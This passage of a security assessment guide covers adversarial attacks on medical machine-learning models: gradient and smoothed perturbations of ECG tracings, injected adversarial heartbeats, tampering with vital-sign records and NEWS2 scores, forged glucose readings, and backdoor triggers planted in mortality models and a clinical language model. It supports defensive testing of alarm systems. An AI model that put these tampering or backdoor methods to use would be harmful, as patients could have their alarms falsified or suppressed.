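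Some cases could have gone unrecognised, so the lack of known cases is only limited evidence that none have occurred. The Contec function left no record of the files it replaced, so an investigator might find nothing afterwards. Most ICU alarms are false, and staff would probably attribute a forged one to movement or a loose lead. A suppressed alarm would be even harder to notice, since the patient may simply seem to have deteriorated suddenly. These possibilities don't show that any case occurred, and they give no basis for estimating a rate.

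The likelihood column is more useful if it records how close an attacker must get, whether anyone has demonstrated the attack on the same model of device, and whether anyone has used it outside a laboratory, rather than a single word such as "low". For a ward that still had the monitors McAfee tested, the entry would be "access to the monitoring network; demonstrated on this model; no known use against patients". For the ECG leads of a different monitor on the same ward, it would be "within about 5 cm with two leads detached; demonstrated only on another device; no known use". The ward should deal with the network first, because that attack needs no one at the bedside and can change several signals at once.

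## Testing models that read heart tracings

After finding a place where someone could alter an ECG, an assessor tests how the alarm model responds. Research on learned ECG classifiers has concentrated on adversarial examples that would fool the program but not a cardiologist, unlike a forged flat line, which would fool both.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each sample of the tracing by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of samples and *w* the list of weights, the score is *w*·*x*, and the classifier reports an abnormal rhythm when the score passes a limit. Suppose an attacker may change each sample by at most *e*. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves a sample up by *e* if its weight is positive and down by *e* if its weight is negative. The score then rises by

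*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Five seconds of ECG at 250 samples a second contain 1,250 samples. If every weight is 0.01 and *e* is 0.05 millivolts, a small fraction of the height of a typical heartbeat, the deliberate change raises the score by 1,250 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.625. With a limit of 0.5, that would push a tracing that scores 0.1 well into the abnormal range. If each sample instead moves up or down by 0.05 millivolts at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by only 0.05 × 0.01 × √1,250, or about 0.018.

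The deliberate change is about 35 times as effective as random noise here. This ratio is the square root of the number of samples, so it would be about 71 for a 20-second recording. A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail badly against deliberate changes of the same size.

With equal weights, the best attack raises the whole tracing by 0.05 millivolts, and the filter that keeps a monitor's baseline flat would remove that shift. A trained classifier has both positive and negative weights, so the attacker raises some samples and lowers others, which is harder to filter out. Neural networks are not linear, but they behave approximately linearly for small enough changes. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* points out that linear models and other kinds of machine learning are vulnerable too, so choosing a simpler model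 is no protection.

### Finding the right changes

To attack a neural network, the attacker needs something that plays the part of the weights. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the network's answer is. Its gradient, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each sample rose slightly. Anyone with full access to the network can calculate it. The fast gradient sign method moves every sample by *e* in the direction that raises the loss:

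*x*′ = *x* + *e* · sign(∇*L*(*x*)).

Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps of size *a*. It recalculates the gradient each time, because the best direction changes as the tracing changes, and then pulls back any sample that has moved more than *e* from its original value:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + *a* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ))).

According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the fast method takes about as much computation as running the network once forwards and once backwards, and projected gradient descent is substantially stronger. A classifier that has withstood only the fast method has therefore not been shown to resist stronger attacks.

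An attacker without access to the network's internals can't calculate its gradient but can attack a substitute model instead. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe an attacker who queries a model many times, trains a substitute on its outputs and creates adversarial examples that fool the substitute. These may also fool the original, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. Wu and colleagues call attacks without inside knowledge the most realistic kind and also the hardest.

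Both gradient methods visibly distort an ECG. The fast gradient sign method uses only the direction of the gradient, so it moves every sample by exactly *e*. Where neighbouring samples move the same way, the change forms a flat step, and where the direction reverses, the change jumps by 2*e* between samples. Projected gradient descent tends to push many samples to the same two limits. Such jumps are lost among the pixels of a photograph, but an ECG is a thin line on a mostly flat background, so they look like square waves, which a heart does not produce.

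Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed the steps by replacing each value of the change with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Averaging a finished attack could cancel some of its effect, so they made the averaging part of the search. Their program adjusts a rough pattern *θ*, smooths it, adds it to the tracing and measures the loss of the result:

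*x*′ = *x* + smooth(*θ*).

The search therefore favours patterns that still fool the network after smoothing.

### How a classifier and two doctors responded

Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a 2017 PhysioNet competition. Each lasted between 9 seconds and about a minute and had one of four labels: normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or noise. They trained a network that had done well in the competition on 90% of the recordings and attacked it on the rest. Before the attack, the network was 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes. The attack made it misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly.

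For tracings with atrial fibrillation, the attack aimed for the label "normal", an error that could suppress an alarm. For all other tracings, any wrong label counted as a success. The 74% success rate therefore includes missed atrial fibrillation, false alarms, and errors that would not trigger a rhythm alarm, such as reading a normal tracing as noise.

The researchers then asked two doctors, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, whether each altered tracing still belonged to the same class as its original. On average, they said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs. This check was essential because, if the alteration had made a normal rhythm really look like atrial fibrillation, the network's new answer would have been correct.

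In another test, the doctors saw an original and an altered tracing together and had to pick out the altered one. They succeeded 95% of the time when the attack was ordinary projected gradient descent and 62% of the time when it was smoothed, compared with 50% for guessing. The specialist scored 65% on the smoothed tracings, which guessing would be unlikely to produce over 100 pairs. The task would be harder on a ward, where a doctor would have no original for comparison.

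*Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. Its abstract describes the same method and kind of single-lead classifier, but calls the altered tracings "invisible to human expert evaluation", which is slightly too strong for a 62% detection rate. A Medical Xpress report on the journal version (2020) repeats the preprint's 74%, along with the 1.4% of tracings that the doctors placed in a different class. However, it describes the 74% as normal tracings that the system mistook for atrial fibrillation, whereas the preprint's figure covers all four classes.

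Han and colleagues also found that the attack did not depend on an exact pattern. They made 1,000 versions of one successful altered tracing by adding small random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misread them all. Of the test tracings they had attacked successfully, 87.6% could still yield adversarial examples after added noise. An attacker may therefore not need to be perfectly precise, though this noise was mild and digital, unlike the interference on a real wire.

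The weakness extends beyond one lead and one network. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, made smooth changes to ECG tracings and tested them on a different network, trained on PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead ECGs. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that were correct, fell from 0.796 to 0.532. Smoothing the altered tracings before classification raised it only to 0.541, as expected when the attacker's changes are already smooth.

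### Adversarial heartbeats in hardware

These attacks altered stored recordings, so the program had the whole tracing available before changing it. Someone interfering with a live signal has to act before the tracing is complete. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) took a step towards live attacks by designing them around the particular properties of ECGs, but tested them only in software. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports that these changes lasted from about 5 to 30 seconds and that the shorter ones worked less well.

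Ono and colleagues designed an "adversarial beat", a signal shorter than a single heartbeat that they could prepare in advance. It had to work on any patient's heartbeat and at any position within it. It also had to pass through the filters that ECG equipment uses and be small enough that the beat detector did not count it as an extra heartbeat. They prepared one version to make a classifier report premature beats from the upper part of the heart, and another to make it report premature beats from the ventricles. In simulation, the first succeeded 65.4% of the time and the second 56.2%. The ventricular version had to be about twice as large, up to 40% of the height of the heartbeat.

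They then attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer and added the prepared signal to the ECG through a wired connection. Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 injections. Over ten trials of each version, the injections produced an average of about five extra upper-heart beats or three extra ventricular beats per trial. The success rate fell from more than half to about one in eight for the upper-heart version and one in thirteen for the ventricular version. Possible reasons include electrical noise in the equipment and errors in matching the length of the injected signal to each heartbeat.

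The classifier was also unreliable without any attack. It labelled about 12 of the volunteer's healthy beats as abnormal in each two-minute control trial, more than twice the number of abnormal labels that the more successful version of the attack added.

This is weak evidence that a subtle hardware attack would work on patients. The researchers tested only false positives, though they expected that an attacker could hide an abnormal rhythm in the same way. They had full knowledge of the classifier, and an ECG specialist could have noticed the injected signal in the tracing. They concluded that the most likely attacker was a member of hospital staff with access to both the device and the details of the model. Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* records that a journal paper on adversarial beats followed in January 2026, but the figures here are from the 2021 version.

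### Larger changes that resemble disease

A different approach is to make a visible change that doctors will mistake for illness. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) searched for a single pattern to add to every recording in a collection. They argue that an invisible pattern, around 0.01 millivolts, can't work on everyone because heartbeats vary too much between people. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in the others, and kept them slow and smooth enough to resemble the heart's own activity.

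The pattern fooled the network it was designed for on 82.46% of recordings. Jia and Liao then tried it on two other types of network and on two other collections of ECGs. For comparison, they made a second pattern of the same maximum size with a standard method and smoothed it only after the search finished.

| Target of the attack | Smoothed during the search | Smoothed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
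| Original network, PTB-XL recordings | 82.46% | 80.27% |
| ResNet network, PTB-XL recordings | 58.09% | 16.60% |
| Network combining convolution and a transformer, PTB-XL recordings | 30.95% | 34.78% |
| Same type as the original network, CPSC2018 recordings | 29.20% | 25.26% |
| Same type as the original network, Chapman-Shaoxing recordings | 35.38% | 31.12% |

Smoothing during the search made little difference in four of the five tests and a very large difference in one. For an assessor, the drop in success when the target network changed is more important. An attacker who had to guess which network a hospital used might fool it on a third of recordings rather than four fifths. That would still be a serious failure rate for a medical device, but an attacker targeting one particular patient could not rely on the attack working.

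Among the successful attacks, 90.2% made the network report a heart attack, although the search had not aimed for any particular diagnosis. The pattern raised the ST segment, the part of the tracing just after the main spike, which is a classic sign of a heart attack. The 82% and the earlier 74% therefore measure different things. Doctors in the 2019 study confirmed that the altered tracings kept their original diagnosis. If *SCAR* adds a convincing sign of a heart attack, a network that reports one has read the tracing correctly but is wrong about the patient.

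Cardiologists might be fooled too, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that one pattern can fool several networks. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes within the 0.2-millivolt limit consistent with plausible disease, but they do not give the number of doctors, tracings or errors. They also do not explain why their main result was 82.46% when success at 0.2 millivolts exceeded 90% in their test of different size limits.

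This kind of attack matters for alarms mainly because it could create false warnings of a heart attack. A doctor who reviews the altered tracing might confirm the warning, whereas in Han and colleagues' tests a doctor would usually have corrected the network. Checking the tracing by eye would then no longer be an independent safeguard, so staff would need other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms or a fresh ECG from another machine.

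### Foundation models

Developers increasingly adapt a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of ECGs, to a particular task. Researchers have mostly tested these models on poor signals rather than deliberately altered ones. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one to cope with noise and missing leads, and it ranked first or second across the conditions they tested on the PTB-XL dataset.

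Many other foundation models handle missing leads badly. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares eight models given only one of the usual 12 leads. It measures their AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. On the full set of PTB-XL labels, five of the eight scored 54% or less, and the best scored 76.3%. A model that handles missing leads badly might fail on a ward that records only a few leads, even without an attack.

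Sharing a foundation model may also expose many hospitals to the same attack. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes an attacker who has full access to a public foundation model for EEGs and a small set of labelled recordings, but can't see or query the private models that others have built from it. The researchers used the public model to design changes aimed at the private ones. The same attack could be tried on ECG products built on a public model, but the EEG results don't show how often it would succeed. An assessor can at least ask a vendor whether the product is built on a public model and, if so, whether anyone has used that model to attack the finished product.

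### Deliberate changes and ordinary noise

Ordinary noise is a useful comparison because every ECG classifier has to handle it. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, took 2,678 recordings, filtered out as much noise as they could, and then added real recordings of baseline drift, electrode movement and body movement. The heart signal had about 3 to 10 times the power of the combined added noise, which is far more noise than an attacker could add unnoticed.

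When Venton and colleagues trained a network on clean ECGs and tested it on noisy ones, its F1 score fell by up to 0.18. When they trained and tested it on ECGs with the same kind of noise, its score was less than 0.05 below the score for clean data. The smooth, deliberate changes in *CPR* lowered a network's score by 0.264. The two studies used different networks and recordings, so their results can't be compared exactly, but they fit the linear example, in which the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

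*TRACE* (2026) describes tests with random noise, missing leads and a slow wave imitating the effect of breathing on the baseline. Only the slow wave changed the ranking of the models trained in the same way. A vendor's result for random noise is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle baseline drift, and weaker evidence of how it will handle an attack.

A hospital could add a digital watermark, a faint pattern, to an ECG to help prove where it came from. *ECGGuard* (2026) warns that the watermark may change a classifier's answer even when the ECG signal is far stronger, because the classifier may respond to the pattern's structure. Even a harmless watermark can therefore act more like an attack than like noise. Anyone who adds one for security should retest the alarm model afterwards.

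According to the same work, rare types of abnormal beat are particularly sensitive, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this. On unaltered recordings from a standard collection, *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) found 93% of ventricular beats but only 32% of premature beats from the upper heart. A fair test gives results for each type of beat separately, before and after the recordings are altered, and includes random changes of the same size as a control.

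### From short recordings to a ward

In most of these tests, the model gives one label to a short diagnostic recording. Foundation models also read short segments. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) lists one that reads ECGs in five-second segments and another that uses ten-second segments. A bedside monitor, however, receives a continuous signal. If its model reads overlapping segments, an injected change appears near the end of one segment and nearer the start of the next, so it has to work in both positions. Ono and colleagues allowed for shifts in position, and their changes were larger and less smooth than those in earlier software-only studies.

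Bedside alarms also often depend on several beats. In the San Francisco study, a run of six abnormal beats at 100 or more a minute set off a ventricular tachycardia alarm. Suppose an attacker tries to inject a false ventricular beat into every heartbeat, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. At the 56.2% success rate from Ono and colleagues' simulation, six successes in a row would take about 70 beats on average, or less than a minute at 100 beats a minute. At the hardware success rate of 3 in 40, they would take about six million beats, or six weeks.

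Successes would probably cluster in practice, which would shorten the six weeks, but the calculation shows how much depends on the step from software to hardware. It also shows that a per-beat success rate can't be treated as a false alarm rate. To suppress the same alarm, an attacker would have to break up every run of six abnormal beats for as long as the dangerous rhythm lasted, though one misread beat per run might be enough.

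*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) attacks a monitor that reads a continuous stream of heartbeats and adapts as doctors confirm or correct its earlier answers. For each heartbeat, the monitor lists every type that seems plausible enough, so the list can include "ventricular" even when the classifier has wrongly called a ventricular beat normal. The monitor becomes more likely to list that type after missing a ventricular beat and slightly less likely after listing one correctly.

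The attack changed only the order in which heartbeats and their diagnoses reached the monitor. By moving the correctly listed beats earlier or the missed ones later, it made the monitor less likely to list a ventricular beat when a chosen one arrived. In the main tests, it suppressed 4 of 6 chosen beats (67%) with one classifier and 6 of 10 (60%) with another, while random reordering suppressed 4.4% and 12.0%, respectively. On a second collection of recordings, the attack suppressed 5 of 15 with each classifier.

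The numbers are small, and every target was a beat that the classifier had already misread. The search also worked on complete recordings, so it could use the heartbeats and diagnoses leading up to each target. Someone attacking a live monitor would know less. The design also requires doctors to keep labelling individual heartbeats, which seems unlikely in a busy ICU. Even so, the experiment shows that checking each waveform can miss an attack on a monitor with a memory, and that the order of the data needs protection too.

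Access is a larger obstacle than timing. Medical Xpress reports that Han and colleagues expected a hacker to struggle to repeat their attack on a real device, because it would require direct access to the data. An attacker with that access, for example on the network between the monitor and the central station, can often replace the whole tracing, as McAfee's researchers did. The attacker has reason to make tiny, carefully calculated changes instead only if the tracing must still look like the patient's own, because a doctor will read it or a program will compare it with other signals.

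Products such as DeepRhythmAI analyze finite recordings, like those in most of the published tests, and a person may review them later. Someone may also have a financial reason to alter them. Ono and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide an abnormal rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment, or that hospital staff might fake one to charge for unnecessary procedures. A vendor's success rate on ten-second recordings is a reason to test a bedside alarm further, using hours of continuous signal and the monitor's own filters, beat detector and alarm rules.

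## Testing models that predict deterioration

A deterioration model receives far fewer values than an ECG classifier. A few seconds of ECG contain more than a thousand values, while a patient in an emergency department may have only a few sets of vital signs recorded. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of four sets per patient in one large US collection. An attacker therefore has fewer values to alter, but each may have a larger effect on the prediction.

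The inputs also arrive at very different rates. In another collection that Keoliya and colleagues used, the ECG ran continuously, vital signs appeared every minute, and laboratories typically measured sodium every two hours. Researchers often arrange such data in a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each hour, and many studies use the first 48 hours of an ICU stay. Much of the grid is empty. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) used a version with 17 variables, in which about 57% of the values were missing.

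Gaps in a patient's data can be informative. A doctor who orders a lactate test probably suspects that something is wrong, so the order itself is a warning, whatever the result. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites models that improved when developers added the timing or frequency of measurements as inputs. An attacker could influence such a model by changing the recorded timing or frequency of measurements, without altering their values.

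### Changing a value, its time or its presence

The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) can serve as a transparent stand-in for a learned model when examining what an attacker can change, because it is a sum of points that anyone can check by hand. Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* notes that British sepsis guidance also uses NEWS2 to grade risk and to set timetables for antibiotics and escalation of care.

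Suppose an alert patient has the readings below. The bands come from the Royal College of Physicians' official chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Reading | True value | Official band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 25 a minute | 25 or more | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 92–93% | 2 |
| Oxygen supply | Room air | Air | 0 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
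| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | | 9 |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team that includes staff with critical care skills when the total score is 7 or more. If an attacker changes the reported breathing rate to 20, it scores 0 and the total falls to 6. A total of 6 still triggers an urgent assessment, so the attack lowers the alarm's urgency but doesn't prevent it. The attack also hides the only individual score of 3, which would have required an urgent review by itself.

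No other single false reading could take this patient below 7, because reporting a normal saturation or pulse would remove only 2 points. To reach 4, the top of the lowest risk band, an attacker would have to forge the breathing rate and either the saturation or the pulse. A much smaller change can create an alarm. If the true breathing rate were 20, reporting it as 21 would add 2 points and raise the total from 6 to 8.

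The attacker may only need to delete genuine readings or change their recorded times. Suppose a nurse recorded a breathing rate of 18 at noon and 25 at four o'clock, and the software scores the latest value it holds. Deleting the second reading leaves 18, and the total is again 6. Swapping the times of the two readings has the same effect.

If a patient has no earlier reading, the effect of deleting one depends on how the software fills gaps. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, copied the last reading forward and, where there was none, entered a normal value. Under that rule, if every breathing rate is deleted, the model receives a normal one. Their neural networks also received a marker showing which values were filled in, so a network could in principle learn to treat those values differently.

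A learned model may use trends, gaps and combinations that NEWS2 ignores, so testers have to find out by experiment how it responds. Recent experiments without an attacker suggest that timing and missing data can strongly affect performance. In *CLIR-Bench* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about clinical time series, shuffling the order of observations accounted for many of the failures. Removing the times lowered accuracy by 6.6% on questions tied to a particular moment. *Rethinking Large Language Models For Irregular Time Series Classification In Critical Care* (2026) describes tests on ECG data with randomly deleted points. As the missing share rose from 10% to 90%, the scores of three methods based on language models fell by 38% to 42%, while a fourth declined more gradually. An attacker would choose which points to delete, so random deletion probably understates the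 problem.

### How few values need to change

Attacks on ECG classifiers usually change every sample a little. But small changes to many entries in a patient record could make it describe a different illness. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for attacks that changed as few entries as possible. They attacked a neural network that predicted death in hospital from 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory results over 48 hours. They had trained and tested it on 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public collection of US ICU data, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91.

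Let *a* be the network's score for its original answer, *b* its score for the answer the attacker wants, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the changes to the entries. The attack used the network's gradients to make this sum as small as possible:

max(*a* − *b*, 0) + *λ*(|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₙ|).

The first term reaches zero when the network's prediction is about to flip. The second penalizes every change, with weight *λ*. When *λ* is large, the search alters only a few entries but has to alter each of them more.

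The attack changed the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, by altering 3% of the entries in each record, or about 27 of 912. No entry changed by more than 15% of its variable's range. If heart rates in the data ranged from 40 to 140, for example, that limit would be 15 beats a minute. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder, so this attack was better at creating alarms than at suppressing them.

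The attack concentrated on the most recent hours, and changing laboratory results was generally more effective than changing vital signs. Sodium and carbon dioxide ranked highest for creating a false prediction of death, and creatinine and sodium for hiding a true one. The highest-ranked vital sign was seventh for both. An attacker who controlled only the bedside monitor therefore couldn't change the most useful inputs, but could change all of them with access to the patient record.

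Sun and colleagues filled the gaps in each record with averages before the attack, so some of the altered entries behind the 3% figure may not correspond to any measurement. An attacker working upstream couldn't change a filled-in value by itself, so the figure does not convert directly into a number of forged readings. Sun and colleagues also had full knowledge of the network, and they aimed to show clinicians which measurements need the most care.

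Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, compared several attacks on a simulated system of eight medical devices. Its classifiers sorted 17,000 sets of readings into 11 states, including high blood pressure, heart attack and sleep. The most effective attack, which uses only a classifier's answers, reduced a decision tree's accuracy of 90.16% by 32.27 percentage points. Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder and succeeded at most 20.43% of the time. The 20.43% figure is probably the better guide to the risk for alarms, since a patient whose heart attack is classified as a stroke will still get attention. Newaz and colleagues combined readings from separate public databases, including a set of synthetic fetal ECGs, which limited the test's realism.

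Some deterioration models rely on codes for diagnoses and prescriptions, which an attacker can add, remove or replace but can't change by a few per cent. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) altered these codes to mislead four research models that ranked patients by how soon they would develop acute kidney injury. The attack needed only the models' outputs. It tried each possible change and gave priority to those that moved the prediction most while keeping the record similar to the original.

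Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured the attack's effect with the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Random ordering gives 0.5. The attack lowered one model's c-index from 0.693 to 0.057, while random changes lowered it only to 0.564. The attack brought all four models below 0.09, so they ranked patients in nearly reverse order, with the least urgent first.

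To get this result, the researchers attacked records throughout a test set of 3,549 patients and used the patients' actual outcomes to decide which way to push each prediction. They argue that an attacker might know from early medical judgement which patients are most urgent, but this would be much less precise than knowing their outcomes. The changes might also be easier to notice than the similarity limit suggests, because a neural network judged the similarity. The attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack (12.4% of cases), which a doctor would be unlikely to overlook.

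### A false glucose reading

An attacker may be able to reach a model through a wireless sensor without touching the hospital's servers. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines a diabetes system in which a glucose sensor sends readings to a phone app over Bluetooth. A learned model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to recommend insulin. If the model predicts a high level when the patient's glucose is low, the recommended insulin could be fatal. The same error could suppress a warning of low glucose.

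The hypothetical attacker could see the meal and insulin data on the phone but could alter only the sensor's readings. Elnawawy and colleagues tested the attack on data from six people with type 1 diabetes. When true glucose was low, the attack produced a false prediction of high glucose in 72.4% to 100% of fasting cases, depending on the patient. After meals, when the forged readings had to be higher to count as abnormal, the range across patients was 28.0% to 100%.

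All the forged readings had to be high, above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient or 180 mg/dL after a meal, so even an accurate model would tend to predict high glucose from them. The experiment mainly shows how heavily the model relies on one sensor. A finger-prick test would reveal the discrepancy, and the attacker in this scenario could not alter its results.

The abstract describes an attack through a Bluetooth flaw reported in earlier research, but the experiment altered a public dataset and did not involve a live Bluetooth connection. It also used a published prediction model as a substitute for DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app whose algorithm is secret. The attack on this similar model succeeded and the Bluetooth route is plausible, but nobody in the case study took control of a patient's app.

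### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also alter the data a model learns from before it goes into use. The crudest form of this poisoning makes the model less accurate. When Newaz and colleagues altered 30% of their training data, three of their four classifiers lost 27 to 28 points of accuracy, though the fourth, a random forest, lost only 2.15. Developers would probably notice a loss of 27 points before releasing a product.

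A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model works normally until a trigger pattern appears in a patient's data. Joe and colleagues created one in models that predicted death using data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They generated a random pattern of small changes, added it to up to 5% of the training records, and gave those records a false label, such as "died" for patients who had survived. The models learned to connect the pattern with the label, so adding it to a new patient's record produced the prediction the attacker wanted.

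The pattern had to resemble ordinary variation. A patient's height should stay constant over two days, for example, while blood pressure may drift. For each variable, Joe and colleagues measured the size of the changes, *t*, as

√(*t*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*t*),

where *C* describes how that variable's 48 hourly values normally vary together. A change that follows the variable's usual pattern counts as small, and an erratic one counts as large. They limited each trigger to a size of 2, compared with an average of 6.89 for random noise on the same scale. They also left missing values missing, so the pattern of gaps gave nothing away.

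The trigger succeeded about 97% of the time on average across three types of model, and accuracy on untouched records hardly changed. False alarms and missed deaths were about equally easy to produce. Missed deaths were harder to produce in the attack by Sun and colleagues because it had to exploit weaknesses the network already had, whereas a backdoor attacker trains the model to make the error.

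However, the attacker needs access twice. In a collection of this size, at most about a thousand training records would need the trigger and a false label, and someone must later add the trigger to the target patient's readings. The trigger covers 17 variables over two days, so an attacker couldn't add it by interfering with one sensor but could with access to the patient record. An insider is the most obvious candidate. Elnawawy and colleagues point out another way to corrupt the training data. Many systems retrain periodically on recent patient data, which compromised equipment serving many patients could gradually contaminate.

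Models that read clinical text have the same weakness. In *BadCLM* (2024), a backdoor in a clinical language model changed predictions of death to survival in 90.3% of cases and was equally effective at changing survival to death. The model still classified about 89% of unmodified cases correctly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same kind of ICU experiment and also finds the attack comparably effective in both directions. An accuracy test on clean data, which a vendor would normally supply, therefore provides almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

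### Critical illness that models miss without an attack

A model may fail to raise an alarm even when every reading is accurate. Pias and colleagues took the records of a few ICU survivors with healthy vital signs and changed one or more signs to dangerous levels. They checked whether models trained to predict death in hospital predicted a high risk for these altered records. They also made 12 cases in which vital signs worsened over 48 hours. The table shows the share of cases that three of the models recognised.

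| Model | One vital sign critical | Several critical | Worsening over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM, a network that reads hours in sequence | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| LSTM that first processes each variable separately | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

Neither LSTM recognised low oxygen saturation or abnormally slow breathing. A transformer, a newer type of network, responded better to several signs but also missed slow breathing. NEWS2 detects slow breathing because doctors designed it to give 3 points for a rate of 8 breaths a minute or less. A learned model depends on examples in its training data, and Pias and colleagues found that theirs contained few extreme values. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, did not reliably help.

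When six vital signs were all critically high, the logistic regression gave every case a lower risk than the healthy patient it was derived from. An attacker could in theory suppress that model's alarm by making the patient look sicker.

Most of the cases were artificial combinations, such as one vital sign at a dangerous level for two days while everything else stayed healthy, so these percentages don't measure miss rates on real wards. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the other labels came from published ranges for vital signs. A patient with a dangerous reading may also survive, so a low predicted risk of death may turn out to be right. Even so, a model that barely reacts to critically slow breathing is a poor basis for an alarm, even if it is accurate on average.

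A model that responds weakly to changes in its inputs complicates any test of tampering. Sun and colleagues attacked only patients whom the network had classified correctly. This is a sensible way to study the attack, but it leaves out patients whom the model would have missed anyway. A low attack success rate can also be misleading. If a model's output doesn't depend on oxygen saturation, forging that reading will never change the output, and the model will look robust because it can't detect a dangerous reading. Pias and colleagues warn that limiting how much a model's output can change when its inputs change, a common approach to robustness, may make this problem worse.

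A risk score can also change too much. Keoliya and colleagues measured how fast scores changed between moments no more than ten minutes apart. On two tasks that involved predicting dangerous laboratory results, a general-purpose language model scored above 10 on their scale, where lower is steadier, while the other five models stayed below 0.03. If a tester altered a reading and the language model's score jumped, the alteration might not be the cause. Like robustness, steadiness is not enough on its own, because a score that never changed would be perfectly steady but useless.

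### Research models and products in use

The attacks by Sun, Newaz, Joe, Nayebi Kerdabadi and their colleagues, and the tests by Pias and colleagues, all targeted research models rather than sepsis products on the market. The attacks also date from 2018 to 2024, so their success rates are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often a current product would fail. The NEWS2 arithmetic does apply directly to wards that use the score, if an attacker can alter the readings.

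Elnawawy and colleagues came closest to assessing deployed products as a group. For each of 20 FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning, they looked for published attacks on the same type of algorithm and for known flaws in compatible equipment. They had to guess the algorithm for several devices, and they caution that a published attack on a similar algorithm does not prove the device is vulnerable. More than 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessment or used methods the researchers considered inadequate.

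More direct evidence shows that deployed models miss patients even when no one is attacking the models. Pias and colleagues cite poor sepsis predictions by software from Epic, a major US supplier of patient record systems. Bayesian Health's model also missed cases in its validation study.

A vendor or hospital can test how a model responds to tampering by altering copies of old records. For a patient like the one in the NEWS2 example, the tester would separately lower the breathing rate from 25 to 20, delete the reading, and swap its time with that of an earlier reading, noting the risk score after each change. The tester should also raise the breathing rate to a critical level in a healthy patient's record. If the score doesn't change there either, a steady score in the first three tests isn't evidence that the model can withstand tampering.

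## Measuring which alarms are created or suppressed

Tests of ECG classifiers and deterioration models usually count how often an altered input changes the model's output. That count does not measure the effect on patient safety, because a wrong output may leave the alarm unchanged. For example, a false "abnormal" label creates no new alarm if one was already sounding for a good reason. The tester has to know whether the alarm would have sounded on the true signal.

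To find out which alarms a manipulation creates or suppresses, a tester can alter a copy of a genuine recording and run the same alarm model on both versions. Ordinary hospital recordings alone can't show this because they contain only the signal that the monitor received.

Alarm creation and alarm suppression need separate denominators, since tampering can create an alarm only where there was silence and suppress one only where an alarm would have sounded:

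creation rate = windows with an alarm only after alteration ÷ windows with no alarm on the original

suppression rate = windows with an alarm only on the original ÷ all windows with an alarm on the original

Suppose the alarm sounds on 50 of 1,000 original windows, and an attack silences 20 of those while setting off 20 new ones. The total is still 50, and only 4% of the model's answers have changed. But the suppression rate is 40% (20 of 50), and the creation rate is about 2% (20 of 950).

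### Genuine recordings with known alarms

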